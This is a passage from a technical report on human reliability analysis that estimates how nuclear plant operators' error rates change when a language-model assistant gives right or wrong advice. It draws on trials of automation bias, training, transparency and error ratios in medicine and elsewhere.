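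Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, measured both. Forty-six physicians working in dermatology each answered 16 questions alone, then saw the answer and sources of a language-model assistant and could change their minds. For each direction, the researchers counted only the cases in which the advice could change the outcome:

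- **Following wrong advice.** When the physician was right and the assistant wrong, physicians gave up their own answer in 17 of 48 cases, so f was 0.35.
- **Rejecting right advice.** When the physician was wrong and the assistant right, physicians failed to adopt its answer in 61 of 171 cases, so r was 0.36.

The published counts also allow a check on the formula for the assisted HEP. The physicians alone were wrong in 29% of the 736 decisions, and the assistant in 12.5%. With these values the formula gives an assisted error rate of 15.9%, but the measured rate was 17.4%. Part of the gap arises because the assistant was wrong more often when the physicians had also been wrong (20%) than when they had been right (9%), which is the effect of shared difficulty described in the last section. The rest comes from six cases in which physicians changed a right answer even though the assistant had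 given the same one.

Both rates need to be measured because they often change together. Across the used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues, f was about 0.61 and r about 0.28. Between two of its interface conditions, f rose from 0.56 to 0.65 while r fell from 0.32 to 0.23. Participants in the second condition were more willing to follow any advice, but they were hardly better at telling right advice from wrong. They followed right advice more often than wrong advice by about 12 percentage points in the first condition and 13 in the second. The change would look harmful to someone who measured only f and beneficial to someone who measured only r.

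A plant could measure f and r in the same simulated events it uses to measure q, if those events produce both right and wrong replies. Operators would record their own diagnosis before they saw the reply, as the physicians did. Otherwise nobody could tell whether an operator followed a wrong reply or had already made the same mistake. The plant would also have to repeat the measurement after a model update or a long period of use, since either could change f and r.

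The number of trials is a serious limit. Chanda and colleagues collected 736 decisions, but in only 48 was the physician right and the assistant wrong, about one per physician. Their 95% confidence interval for f runs from 0.22 to 0.49. A plant could estimate a rate for its operators as a group but could not realistically assign a level to each one. Inserting more wrong replies would give more data, but operators who often met them would probably become more suspicious than they are in normal work.

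### Whether training changes reliance

Hildebrandt recommends training that exposes operators to invented facts, excessive agreement and generic replies from AI. According to the wiki's *Automation Bias* page, operators who have experienced AI errors are less likely to trust AI blindly. The experiments only partly support this claim, and none involved plant operators.

In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) randomly assigned 36 Estonian high school students to read either a short introduction to ChatGPT or a longer text with its limitations, examples of its mistakes and advice on using it. Each student then solved eight mathematics puzzles with ChatGPT's recommendations, half of which were wrong. Students who had read the longer text followed 48.7% of the wrong recommendations, compared with 55.9%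 in the control group, a difference that could easily be chance. But they rejected 36.8% of the correct recommendations, compared with 19.1% in the control group, a statistically significant difference.

The students' rates can be put into the formula, with q at 0.05, to illustrate what such a change would do to an operator.

| Unassisted HEP | Assisted HEP, control group's rates | Assisted HEP, longer text's rates |
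|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.030 | 0.028 |
| 0.1 | 0.048 | 0.062 |

The training helps slightly on the easier task and hurts on the harder one, where correct advice is worth more. As with accuracy, no single multiplier could represent both effects. But the experiment is weak evidence about training in general, because the students spent about four minutes on the longer text and did not report knowing significantly more about ChatGPT's limitations than the control group did.

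Puppart and Aru also cite earlier studies, from 2021 and 2023, in which short texts did reduce over-reliance. Those studies used simulated AI systems, which people may trust differently from ChatGPT. Peters and Scharlau, however, ran an image-classification experiment in which the advice became worse over time. Urging participants to be sceptical did not improve their performance and tended to worsen it, according to *Study published do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI*, an announcement from the researchers' own centre, TRR 318.

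Longer training has not removed the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of AI literacy training. They diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. One group received error-free recommendations, while the other received recommendations with deliberate errors in three cases. The group given errors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the other group. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points.

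Only half the cases contained errors, so the loss on those cases was probably nearer 28 points. About 70% of the physicians consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's summary, so the effect on those who read a wrong recommendation may have been larger still. The trial shows that trained physicians remain vulnerable to wrong recommendations, but it had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether the 20 hours of training made them less vulnerable.

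The clearest benefit comes from a study of schoolchildren, *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*. Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) gave 76 French pupils aged 13 to 15 a two-hour workshop on how language models fail, with practice in judging and improving replies. Two days later, these pupils and a control group of 40 solved six science problems with a chatbot. Some of the suggested questions lacked necessary information and tended to produce poor replies. The workshop group accepted 51.5% of these questions, compared with 66.7% in the control group. After accepting one, workshop pupils asked a follow-up question 59% of the time, compared with 28% for the control group. The workshop group also judged the replies more accurately and got modestly better final scores.

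The researchers assigned whole classes rather than individual pupils, and excluded 27 workshop pupils who missed the test, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Still, practice with poor replies seems more promising than reading a text about them. A test of Hildebrandt's recommendation would have to separate the effect of such practice from the rest of the training, and no study here does that.

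Better questions make wrong replies less frequent, which lowers q, whereas better judgment of the replies lowers f. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026) found a similar effect when they taught people about AI and how to phrase requests. The training made the AI less likely to repeat users' wrong rankings back to them, but users' errors still got into its advice. The questions used to measure q should therefore include some with a mistaken premise, like the earlier one about falling pressure "after the rupture".

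### Literacy scores and performance

Most AI literacy scales ask people to rate themselves. *Four Types of LLM Reliance and Their Predictors Among Undergraduate Writers* includes a six-item core scale and links higher literacy to more strategic and less dependent use of AI. This finding is about how students write with AI, not whether they catch wrong answers. The scale in *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) covers data literacy, applying AI, understanding it, detecting it, ethics and programming. After a training exercise in which they played the part of a language model, people had a higher total score than the control group (55.2 against 51.4), but the two groups did not differ significantly on the items closest to f, which cover recognising and resisting persuasion by AI.

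In a direct test by Clerc and colleagues, a 24-item questionnaire on generative AI did not reliably predict how pupils used the chatbot or how well they solved the problems. The questionnaire also had items on trust, attitude and usefulness, so its total score did not measure knowledge alone. Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse* reports on a study in which more AI-literate users of ChatGPT overestimated their own performance more than novices did. An operator who scores high on AI literacy might therefore be less inclined to check the advice.

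By contrast, Puppart and Aru cite a 2021 study in which clinicians who said they were "not at all familiar" with machine learning were seven times more likely to choose a treatment that matched the AI's recommendation than those who were "extremely familiar". But choosing what the AI recommends is a mistake only when the recommendation is wrong. None of these scales has been shown to predict how often people follow wrong advice, so a literacy score is not a sound basis for setting a performance shaping factor's level or multiplier.

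Training on the particular assistant is easier for an analyst to use, because the analyst can check what it covered, when it took place and which model version it concerned, and can rate it under the existing training factor. If the plant measured f and r with operators who had that training, those rates already include its effect, and the analyst should not credit it again.

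## Explanation quality and interface transparency

Like training, the wording of an AI reply and the screen around it can change how often operators follow wrong advice (f) and reject right advice (r). HRA methods treat good presentation as lowering the HEP. For AI advice this is only partly true, because people may also be more likely to accept a wrong answer when it is clear and comes with reasons.

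### What the terms cover

The proposals and experiments use "transparency" and "communication quality" for at least four properties. The table separates them for the tube-rupture case.

| Property | Example with it | Example without it |
|---|---|---|
| Specificity | The reply names steam generator B | The reply lists general signs of a tube rupture |
| Clarity | The name is in the first line | The name is at the end of a long paragraph |
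| Explanation of the answer | The reply gives the readings that point to B | The reply gives only the name |
| Transparency of the system | A note on the screen states that the assistant has no data on valve positions | The operator has to guess what data the assistant has |

A reply can have any of these properties without the others, but Hildebrandt's two factors mix them. *Performance Shaping Factors* defines "AI-operator communication quality" as the clarity and specificity of the AI's output, and "recommendation specificity" as whether the AI gives actionable guidance or generic observations. An analyst who used both factors would penalise a vague reply twice. The first definition also contrasts vague advice with "well-reasoned" recommendations, so it partly covers explanation too. The simplest fix is to limit communication quality to clarity and rate explanation separately. Neither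 definition covers what the operator can see of the system's state and limits.

### Seeing into and seeing through

Skraaning and Jamieson, who study automation in nuclear control rooms, distinguish two kinds of transparency. According to Bye, seeing-into transparency explains the automation itself to the user, and seeing-through transparency explains its function or use. Bye does not expect seeing-into transparency from AI, because he regards its inner workings as a black box that formal methods probably cannot explain. He thinks seeing-through transparency may be achievable, for example if the system gives the reasons and judgement behind its conclusions.

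The researchers' own definitions differ from this. In *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency* (Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe, 2020), seeing-into transparency means that operators can observe the automation's responsibilities, capabilities, goals, activities, inner workings, performance and effects. Seeing-through transparency means the automation seems invisible, so operators feel they are working directly on the task. A reply that includes its reasons makes the assistant more visible, so under these definitions it belongs with seeing-into transparency. Two analysts could therefore give the same assistant opposite ratings for seeing-through transparency, each citing a source. Skraaning and colleagues saw the potential for confusion and recommended calling the seeing-into sense "apparency".

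Skraaning and colleagues' example of seeing-through design is MCAS, the flight control software in the 737 MAX crash that Jafarli and Al-Douri analysed. Boeing assumed pilots would never need to intervene in MCAS and left it out of the crew manual. Skraaning and colleagues do not conclude that automation should always be visible. Electronic stability control in cars also works unnoticed, and they expect that showing everything would overload operators.

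Skraaning and colleagues also describe three depths of understanding that operators might have of future automation. Full comprehension is a deep functional understanding of its inner workings. Attainable comprehension means that operators can form a simplified rationale for the decisions of an otherwise opaque system. Minimal comprehension goes with automation that seems invisible. A language-model assistant could offer at most attainable comprehension. However, Skraaning and colleagues intend the simplified rationale to help operators justify the automation's decisions and build trust in them. A language model can write a rationale for a wrong diagnosis as easily as for a right one, so its rationale may lead operators to trust a diagnosis they should reject.

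### Which way the scale should run

Under SPAR-H, the presentation of a reply fits best under the interface factor, where a "good" rating has a multiplier of 0.5. Suppose steam generator A has ruptured, and a stuck dump valve is lowering the pressure on steam generator B's steam line. The assistant writes that B has ruptured because its steam line pressure is falling. The reply is clear and specific, and the operator can confirm the falling pressure on the panels. An analyst judging by presentation alone would rate the reply "good" and halve the diagnosis HEP from 0.02 to 0.01, although the HEP should have gone up because the diagnosis is wrong.

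The same explanation could also help an operator catch the mistake. An operator who knows the valve is stuck open will realise that the falling pressure proves little, whereas a reply that only named B would give them nothing to check. An explanation can therefore raise or lower f, depending on what the operator knows and has time to verify.

The formula for the assisted HEP shows the effect of explanations that make people more likely to accept both correct and incorrect advice. In this hypothetical example, the assistant is wrong 5% of the time, and an explanation lowers r from 0.1 to 0.05 and raises f from 0.4 to 0.5.

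| Situation | Unassisted HEP | HEP with a bare answer | HEP with an explained answer | Multiplier this implies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right advice | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.5 |
| Wrong advice | 0.1 | 0.46 | 0.55 | 1.2 |
| Weighted average | 0.1 | 0.033 | 0.032 | 0.99 |
| Weighted average | 0.01 | 0.021 | 0.026 | 1.2 |

When the advice is right, the explanation has the same effect as SPAR-H's "good" level, but when the advice is wrong, the explanation makes failure more likely. Averaged over both cases, it barely changes the number of errors on the harder task and increases errors by a fifth on the easier one. No single multiplier for "good explanation" would be correct in all four rows.

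If Δf is the rise in f and Δr the fall in r, the explanation changes the assisted HEP by

q × (1 − h) × Δf − (1 − q) × h × Δr

When Δf and Δr are equal, this is negative only if h is greater than q. Making advice more persuasive therefore helps if the operator alone would be wrong more often than the assistant, and otherwise does harm. In the used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues, f and r shifted by nearly equal amounts between two interfaces. With the rates measured there and q at 0.05, changing the interface would lower the assisted HEP from 0.061 to 0.056 for the harder task and raise it from 0.031 to 0.035 for the easier one.

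Greater specificity can also raise or lower the HEP. A vague reply leaves the operator with roughly the unassisted HEP, while a specific one leads to the assisted HEP. Going from vague to specific advice, without an explanation, therefore multiplies the HEP by 0.33 in the harder task and by 2.1 in the easier one. Hildebrandt calls wrong specific advice a strong driver of automation bias, which would make f higher for specific replies and raise the easier task's multiplier above 2.1.

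### Transparency in earlier automation

Most experiments on transparency concern automation that predates language-model advice. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) describes the three that come closest to a control room. Licensed crews worked in a full-scope nuclear simulator at HAMMLAB, a research laboratory in Halden, Norway. In the first two experiments, crews performed better when local automation, including interlocks, controllers and protection functions, was made visible. In the third, an automated procedure system with its own displays took control of plant operations, and the benefit did not appear.

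The benefit seen in the first two experiments may not carry over to a transparent assistant. An interlock has a short list of possible states, and a display can show which one applies. The assistant in the tube-rupture case handles the whole diagnosis, so it is more like the procedure system, although it never takes control. The third experiment differed from the others in both the kind of automation and the kind of display, so it is hard to tell which difference removed the benefit. Skraaning and Jamieson advise caution about extending the principle to automation that acts as an agent.

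Reviews of the wider literature differ on whether transparency helps. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2024) reviewed 17 experiments and found an overall trend in favour of transparency, but the results varied with the task and the type of agent. Later researchers cite *Meta-analysis Qualifying and Quantifying the Benefits of Automation Transparency* (Sargent, Walters and Wickens, 2023), along with two narrative reviews, as evidence that transparency can go with more accurate use of automation without added time or workload. However, Rajabiyazdi pooled ten studies in *The Effects of Automation Transparency on Human Performance* (University of Toronto, 2023) and could not conclude that transparency improves task performance on average.

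One reason for such disagreement is that average performance depends on how often the advice in an experiment is right. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, Tatasciore and colleagues (2024) reported results separately for correct and incorrect advice. In their experiment, 131 students chose between two uncrewed vehicles for each mission, using advice from a recommender that was right 75% of the time. Each student completed 100 missions with a low-transparency display and 100 with a high-transparency one, with up to 25 seconds per mission. The high-transparency display showed how the recommender had scored each vehicle and which environmental factors it had considered.

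Among students who saw no confidence ratings, the results were:

| Outcome | Low transparency | High transparency |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted right advice | 85% | 91% |
| Rejected wrong advice | 72% | 73% |
| Time for a correct decision | 11.9 seconds | 10.7 seconds |

With a recommender that was right 75% of the time, these rates mean that students decided correctly about 82% of the time with low transparency and 87% with high transparency. Nearly all of the improvement came from accepting right advice more often. Transparency made students better at telling right advice from wrong, but it also made them more inclined to agree, so they rejected wrong advice about as often with high transparency as with low.

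This happened even though the display contained evidence of each mistake. If the recommender had overlooked a factor such as rain, its symbol was missing from the graph. The students also learned after every mission whether the advice had been right, which an operator in a real accident would not. A language model's explanation would often be less helpful, because text has no fixed place for each fact, so omissions are harder to notice.

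Tatasciore and colleagues also describe earlier experiments with similar tasks. In Bhaskara and colleagues (2021), greater transparency made people less likely to reject wrong advice. In Gegoff and colleagues (2023), it helped people reject wrong advice if they had been told the automation was less reliable, but not if they had been told it was highly reliable. The latter case matters for nuclear work because a plant would presumably introduce an assistant only after finding it reliable.

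#### Showing confidence and prompting checks

Showing how confident the system is can also make its limits visible. Half the students saw a label on each recommendation, either "highly confident" (right 90% of the time) or "somewhat confident" (right 60% of the time). The labels made no overall difference to accuracy, but students did use them. They accepted 91% of correct advice with the higher label and 87% with the lower one, but rejected only 64% of wrong advice with the higher label and 74% with the lower one. The label moved f and r in opposite directions, much as the explanation does in the illustration. An assistant that expresses confidence in a wrong diagnosis could therefore be worse than one that expresses none.

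In *Calibrating reliance on automated advice*, another experiment with uncrewed vehicles, people whose trust was inappropriate were told to take their time and check the display. This instruction did not improve their use of the automation, but a more transparent display did. The Psychonomic Society's *Transparency in AI-assisted systems impacts human decisions* describes a computer-aided detection experiment in which transparency did not affect missed targets but increased false alarms when the aid was only 33% or 66% accurate.

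The most impressive figures for transparency come from a simulation with no human participants. In *When to Trust the Machine*, Hani, Margondai and colleagues (2026) modelled 24,000 users of an automated driving assistant, each making 1,000 decisions. Full transparency reduced the gap between trust and actual reliability by 42.5%. But a modelled user reacts to an explanation only as its programmers specify, so this figure cannot be the basis for a human performance factor. Hani and colleagues also cite Tatasciore and colleagues as finding that confidence cues improved the rejection of faulty advice. Rejection was better with the lower confidence label than with the higher one, but showing labels did not improve it compared with showing none.

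### Explanations and wrong reversals

*Unveiling the hidden layer* (Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on the mistake that f describes. The researchers asked 200 people to judge whether each of twelve used cars was worth more or less than $15,000. Participants gave an answer, saw the AI's answer and could then change their own. The advice came from a machine-learning classifier, not a language model. For 102 participants, the advice included a chart of how much each feature of the car had contributed to the result. The classifier was 98% accurate on its test data, so the researchers altered some of its inputs until only half of its advice was right.

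Over the twelve tasks, participants changed a right answer to a wrong one about once on average and a wrong answer to a right one 0.6 times, so with advice this poor, changing answers lowered their overall accuracy.

Matschak and colleagues then used a statistical model to trace how the feeling that the AI was transparent related to wrong reversals. The model divides the relationship into three paths, each with a coefficient for its strength and direction:

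- The direct path was negative (−0.255), so people who understood the advice better were less likely to be misled by it.
- A second path ran through trust in the AI's competence and was positive (0.211).
- The remaining path ran through the belief that the AI was responsible for the result, and was also positive (0.217).

The paths' combined effect is 0.173, so people who found the AI more transparent made more wrong reversals overall. The responsibility path may be weaker in a control room, where the crew answers for the diagnosis whatever the assistant wrote, but there is no similarly obvious reason for the trust path to be weaker there.

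However, these results concern participants' impressions, and the explanations had a much smaller effect. Seeing the charts raised perceived transparency only modestly (0.192). The correlation between seeing them and making wrong reversals was 0.105, which could easily be due to chance in a sample of 200. Participants also rated the AI after finishing all the tasks, so those who had often switched to its answers may have rated it highly for that reason. The experiment suggests a plausible way that explanations could raise f, but it is weak evidence that they do and gives no basis for a multiplier.

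Text from a language model may have a different effect from a chart. Matschak and colleagues recommend testing natural-language explanations, among other formats. The trial by Chanda and colleagues cannot show whether the effects differ, because the physicians always saw the language model's sources together with its answers.

### What an analyst could rate

The best-known candidate for a set of levels is the Situation Awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model, which comes from military research. Its lowest level covers the system's goals, the next adds its reasoning, and the highest adds the outcomes it expects. In the tube-rupture case, a reply at the highest level would name steam generator B, give the readings that point to it, and predict that its water level will keep rising after the crew shuts off its feedwater. The operator could check that prediction on the panels.

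Skraaning and colleagues reviewed the experiments behind the model and found it unproven. Designers had put the same kind of information at different levels, sometimes within a single interface, and performance did not always improve from one level to the next. HRA analysts are unlikely to apply the levels more consistently than the people who study them. In 2020, an IEEE working group was drafting measurable levels of transparency for autonomous systems, with separate requirements for users, safety certifiers and accident investigators.

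Analysts would probably agree more often on features that are simply present or absent, as many attributes in IDHEAS-ECA are. They could check whether the screen shows what plant data the assistant has, whether a reply lists the readings it relies on, and whether operators record their own diagnosis before seeing the answer. Matschak and colleagues suggest this last feature as a safeguard, along with warnings that an explanation may be imprecise and a requirement to justify any change of mind. They did not test these safeguards, and a sensible feature may have no effect, as the failed instruction to check the display shows.

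Of the four properties, system transparency is the most plausible candidate for a scale on which a higher rating always means a lower chance of operator error. An operator who knows that the assistant has no data on valve positions has reason to doubt its account of a falling pressure, but not a reply that does not depend on valves. This reasoning is not based on measurements, and it assumes that operators remember the limit when it matters. Ratings for explanation and specificity are meaningful only if right and wrong advice are treated separately.

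Any of these ratings could overlap with others. IDHEAS-ECA already has a factor for system transparency, and an analyst should not penalise the same hidden limit under both that factor and a new one. Transparency and trust are also hard to separate. In the experiment by Matschak and colleagues, ratings of the AI's transparency and competence correlated at 0.77, higher than the correlation Boring found between time and stress in SPAR-H ratings. An analyst who gave transparency and competence separate multipliers would largely count the same impression twice.

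Reading an explanation also takes time, which belongs in the estimate of time required, not in the quality rating. The students decided slightly faster with the fuller display, but they had compact graphs in a familiar format. A stressed operator reading several paragraphs might well be slower.

As with training, values of f and r measured with the finished interface already include the effect of its explanations. To isolate that effect, a plant would have to repeat the measurement without explanations, as one trial with clinical vignettes did, and report the results for right and wrong advice separately.

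## Setting levels and multipliers from evidence

An analyst can borrow a multiplier from an existing factor, ask experts to estimate one, or calculate one from measured error rates. All three methods need levels to be defined first, because a multiplier compares one level with another. For AI advice, the easiest levels to define are no advice, correct advice and wrong advice, and most trials that counted errors compared two of these.

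### Borrowing and asking experts

Borrowing values from earlier work is quick, and SPAR-H took most of its multipliers from THERP. Among the AI proposals, Wen borrowed error probabilities from IDHEAS-DATA, and Jafarli and Al-Douri borrowed theirs from Levine. A borrowed value is right only if the new condition affects people about as much as the old one. To borrow a value for a wrong reply from an AI assistant, the analyst has to assume that a misleading paragraph beside correct panels does as much harm as a misleading panel.

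An analyst might get a multiplier from experts by asking how many of 100 crews would fail a task without the assistant and how many would fail with it, then dividing the second answer by the first. Xing and colleagues list expert judgment on HEPs among the sources for IDHEAS-DATA, and Wen relied on experts to combine factors. But an expert who has never watched a crew work with a language model has little to base the second answer on.

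People can also be wrong about their own behaviour. Stein describes a cockpit research programme in which pilots said they would not shut down an engine because of a false automated alert, but did so in the simulator. A partial safeguard is to have the experts first estimate the results of trials they have not seen, and to give less weight to those whose estimates are far off.

Hildebrandt's multipliers are only illustrative, and the other proposals include none. No proposal calculates a multiplier from the errors of people who took AI advice, although medical researchers have published trials that make the calculation possible.

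### Error ratios from clinical trials

The calculation is the one behind a weight in IDHEAS-ECA: the error rate with the condition divided by the rate without it.

Stein cites a 2003 study by Tsai, Fridsma and Gatti, who gave medical residents deliberately wrong computer readings of electrocardiograms (ECGs). The residents' accuracy fell from 57% to 48%, so their error rate rose from 43% to 52%, a ratio of 0.52 / 0.43, or about 1.2.

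*Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and Shepard, 2023) tested a prediction model, not a language model. According to The Hospitalist, 457 hospital clinicians in 13 US states judged vignettes of patients with acute respiratory failure. Their baseline accuracy was 73%. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that accuracy fell to 61.7% when the model was systematically biased, and to 63.9% when the biased model also gave explanations. The error rate was therefore about 1.4 times the baseline without explanations and 1.3 times with them, a difference that could be due to chance.

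The explanations had only a weak effect even though they revealed the bias. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one case in which they showed that the model was using low bone density in patients over 80, which is irrelevant to the diagnosis. With an unbiased model, accuracy rose by 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points, for an error ratio between 0.84 and 0.89.

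A larger ratio comes from *The effect of erroneous computer interpretation of ECGs on resident decision making*, in which residents read a single ECG. Of those shown a wrong computer interpretation, 30% recommended a procedure to restore blood flow to the heart, compared with 10% of those not shown one. If every such recommendation was a mistake, the error ratio is 3. But the wrong interpretation did not affect how the residents read the ECG, so scoring only their readings would have given a ratio of about 1. For the tube rupture, this is a reason to record both the operator's stated diagnosis and which steam generator the operator isolates.

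#### Trials with language models

In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025) showed 50 US physicians a video of a patient with chest pain. The physicians answered four questions. After each answer, they saw or asked for GPT-4's advice and could then change their answer. Accuracy rose from 47% to 65% among physicians who saw a white male patient, and from 63% to 80% among those who saw a Black female patient. The ratios of the error rate after advice to the error rate before it are 0.66 and 0.54, respectively.

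These figures compare the physicians' answers before and after they used GPT-4. Goh and colleagues randomised the patient in the video, not the advice, and no group reconsidered its answers without GPT-4, so part of the gain may come from reconsidering. Much of the gain also came from one question that only 12% of the physicians had answered correctly at first. When Goh and colleagues repeated some of the prompts in May 2024, the model did not always recommend the same option, so this ratio may apply only to one version of the model.

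Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, randomised the advice. Thirteen Spanish family physicians held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, some with a language-model assistant that listened and suggested diagnoses. The correct diagnosis was among the physician's top three in 62.3% of consultations without the assistant and 74.6% with it, for an error ratio of 0.67. Consultations took 10.7% longer with the assistant. The physicians without the assistant could not look anything up, which probably exaggerates the assistant's benefit, and one of the three authors is affiliated with the assistant's maker.

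| Trial | Advice | Errors without advice | Errors with advice | Error ratio | Highest possible ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tsai and colleagues | Wrong | 43% | 52% | 1.2 | 2.3 |
| Jabbour and colleagues | Biased | 27% | 38.3% | 1.4 | 3.7 |
| Jabbour and colleagues | Biased, with explanations | 27% | 36.1% | 1.3 | 3.7 |
| ECG trial on blood-flow procedures | Wrong | 10% | 30% | 3.0 | 10 |
| Goh and colleagues, white male patient | GPT-4's own answers | 53% | 35% | 0.66 | 1.9 |
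| Goh and colleagues, Black female patient | GPT-4's own answers | 37% | 20% | 0.54 | 2.7 |
| Cusacovich and colleagues | Assistant's own suggestions | 37.7% | 25.4% | 0.67 | 2.7 |

The trial of AI-trained physicians in Pakistan doesn't fit in the table because all the participants were offered advice. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, the physicians' first choice of diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases when all the advice was sound and in 76.1% when half of it contained errors. The error rate was therefore 2.5 times as high with the flawed set of advice. If the extra mistakes all fell on the cases with bad advice, the ratio for those cases was about 4. Both ratios use sound advice as the baseline, so multiplying an unassisted HEP by either would be incorrect.

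#### The Ohio State study

In *Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings*, Morey, Rayo and Woods (2025) gave 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses ten historical patient cases. The participants saw each case with no AI help, with a predicted chance of an emergency, with notes on the relevant data, or with both. They then rated their concern for the patient on a ten-point scale. They performed well if they gave high ratings to patients who were heading for an emergency and low ratings to the others.

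*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025), the researchers' own account of their study, reports that participants did 53% to 67% better when the predictions were most correct and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. Performance was measured as how much more concern participants showed for patients in danger than for patients who were safe, so a fall of more than 100% means that, on average, they worried more about the safe patients.

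The study is strong evidence that wrong advice can overturn sound judgment, but it gives no error ratio. A nurse whose concern rating falls from 8 to 6 might still call a doctor, so counting errors would have required a threshold for action, such as a rating at which the nurse has to call for help. Control room experiments should ask participants to make a decision instead of giving a rating.

### Why the ratios do not transfer

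The last column of the table shows why these ratios are difficult to use in HRA. An error rate cannot exceed 100%, so the highest possible ratio is 1 divided by the baseline error rate. The residents in the study by Tsai and colleagues were wrong 43% of the time without the computer. Even if they had all copied every wrong reading, the ratio would have been 2.3. A trial with that baseline could not produce the multiplier of 10 that SPAR-H gives for a poor interface.

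Control room tasks usually have far lower HEPs, so the same tendency to follow wrong advice would give a much larger ratio, because more of the answers it changes would otherwise have been correct. Under the four-branch formula for advice, the chance of failure when the advice is wrong is f + (1 − f) × h, where f is the rate of following wrong advice and h is the unassisted error rate. For the ECG readings, 0.52 = f + (1 − f) × 0.43, so f is about 0.16. With the same f and an h of 0.01, the chance of failure is 0.17, a ratio of 17 compared with 1.2 for the ECG readings.

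The other trials of wrong advice give more similar results when analysed this way. Their error ratios range from 1.3 to 3, but f is 0.15 for the biased predictions, 0.12 for the biased predictions with explanations and 0.22 for the blood-flow procedure. Most of the difference between the ratios therefore comes from how often the clinicians were wrong on their own. These values assume that wrong advice never leads anyone to the right answer. They are lower than the 0.35 that Chanda and colleagues measured directly with a language-model assistant.

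*Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter* reports a similar result outside the laboratory, in routine Swedish primary care. Software had wrongly diagnosed one of these two heart rhythm disorders in 89 patients, and physicians left 36 of the errors (40%) uncorrected. Some of the physicians might have made the same mistake without the software, so f was probably lower than 0.40. Only 12 of the 36 patients received unnecessary blood-thinning treatment, so the error count again depends on whether the researcher counts uncorrected diagnoses or unnecessary treatments.

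When the advice is correct, the formula gives a failure probability of r × h, where r is the rate of rejecting correct advice and h is the baseline. The ratio is therefore r whatever the baseline, and a ratio such as 0.66 could in principle carry over to a task with an HEP of 0.01. But the physicians mostly misjudged an ambiguous case. A trained operator who misreads a clear rupture has more likely overlooked something, and advice may correct oversights at a different rate.

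#### Odds ratios

The usual statistical remedy for the ceiling is the odds ratio, which is the odds of an error with the condition divided by the odds without it. The odds of an error are the probability of an error divided by the probability of no error. Odds have no upper limit, so a high baseline does not cap the ratio.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment that shows the benefit of using odds ratios. Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The error ratios, 4.0 and 3.1, look fairly similar only because an error rate cannot exceed 100% and the inexperienced readers had already reached 80.2%. The odds ratios,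 which have no upper limit, are 16 and 5.6.

The odds ratio also differs less than the error ratio between the two groups of physicians in the GPT-4 trial. Both groups improved by about 18 percentage points, but their error ratios were 0.66 and 0.54 because they started from different levels. Their odds ratios were 0.48 and 0.43. The odds ratio fits naturally into SPAR-H's correction for three or more negative factors, which multiplies the odds of failure.

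One practical drawback of odds ratios is that the published figure depends on the statistical model. Cusacovich and colleagues report an adjusted odds ratio of 2.68 in favour of correct diagnosis, but the ratio calculated from their percentages is only about 1.8. The adjusted figure describes the change in odds for a given physician and a given case, and averaging over easy and hard cases brings the ratio closer to 1. An analyst estimating an HEP for an average crew would therefore need a different figure from the same trial than one estimating an HEP for a specific crew in a specific scenario.

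The other drawback is that estimates become unstable when few people give one of the possible answers. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* reports an odds ratio of 45.9 for the effect of biased model responses on physicians' revised answers, but the 95% confidence interval, from about 6 to 5,868, is too wide for an analyst to choose a multiplier.

The more serious objection is that an odds ratio transfers to a rare error only if the advice multiplies the odds of error by the same amount at every level of difficulty. The table applies Tsai and colleagues' results to easier tasks under three assumptions about what stays the same.

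| Unassisted HEP | HEP with wrong advice, same error ratio (1.2) | Same odds ratio (1.4) | Same rate of following wrong advice (0.16) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| 0.1 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.24 |
| 0.01 | 0.012 | 0.014 | 0.17 |
| 0.001 | 0.0012 | 0.0014 | 0.16 |

All three assumptions fit the trial exactly, but their estimates differ by a factor of more than ten at an HEP of 0.01. The odds ratio is hardly better than the plain ratio there, because the two are nearly equal for rare errors. The last column gives the highest estimates, which are probably too high for the easiest tasks because people with clear evidence should be harder to mislead. How much harder is unknown, and more trials with difficult cases would not measure it.

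### How four factors count one problem

An analyst could get the HEP badly wrong by combining the multipliers for the proposed factors, even if each multiplier is sound, because accuracy, trust, explanation and transparency all affect the HEP largely through the same event, the operator accepting a wrong reply.

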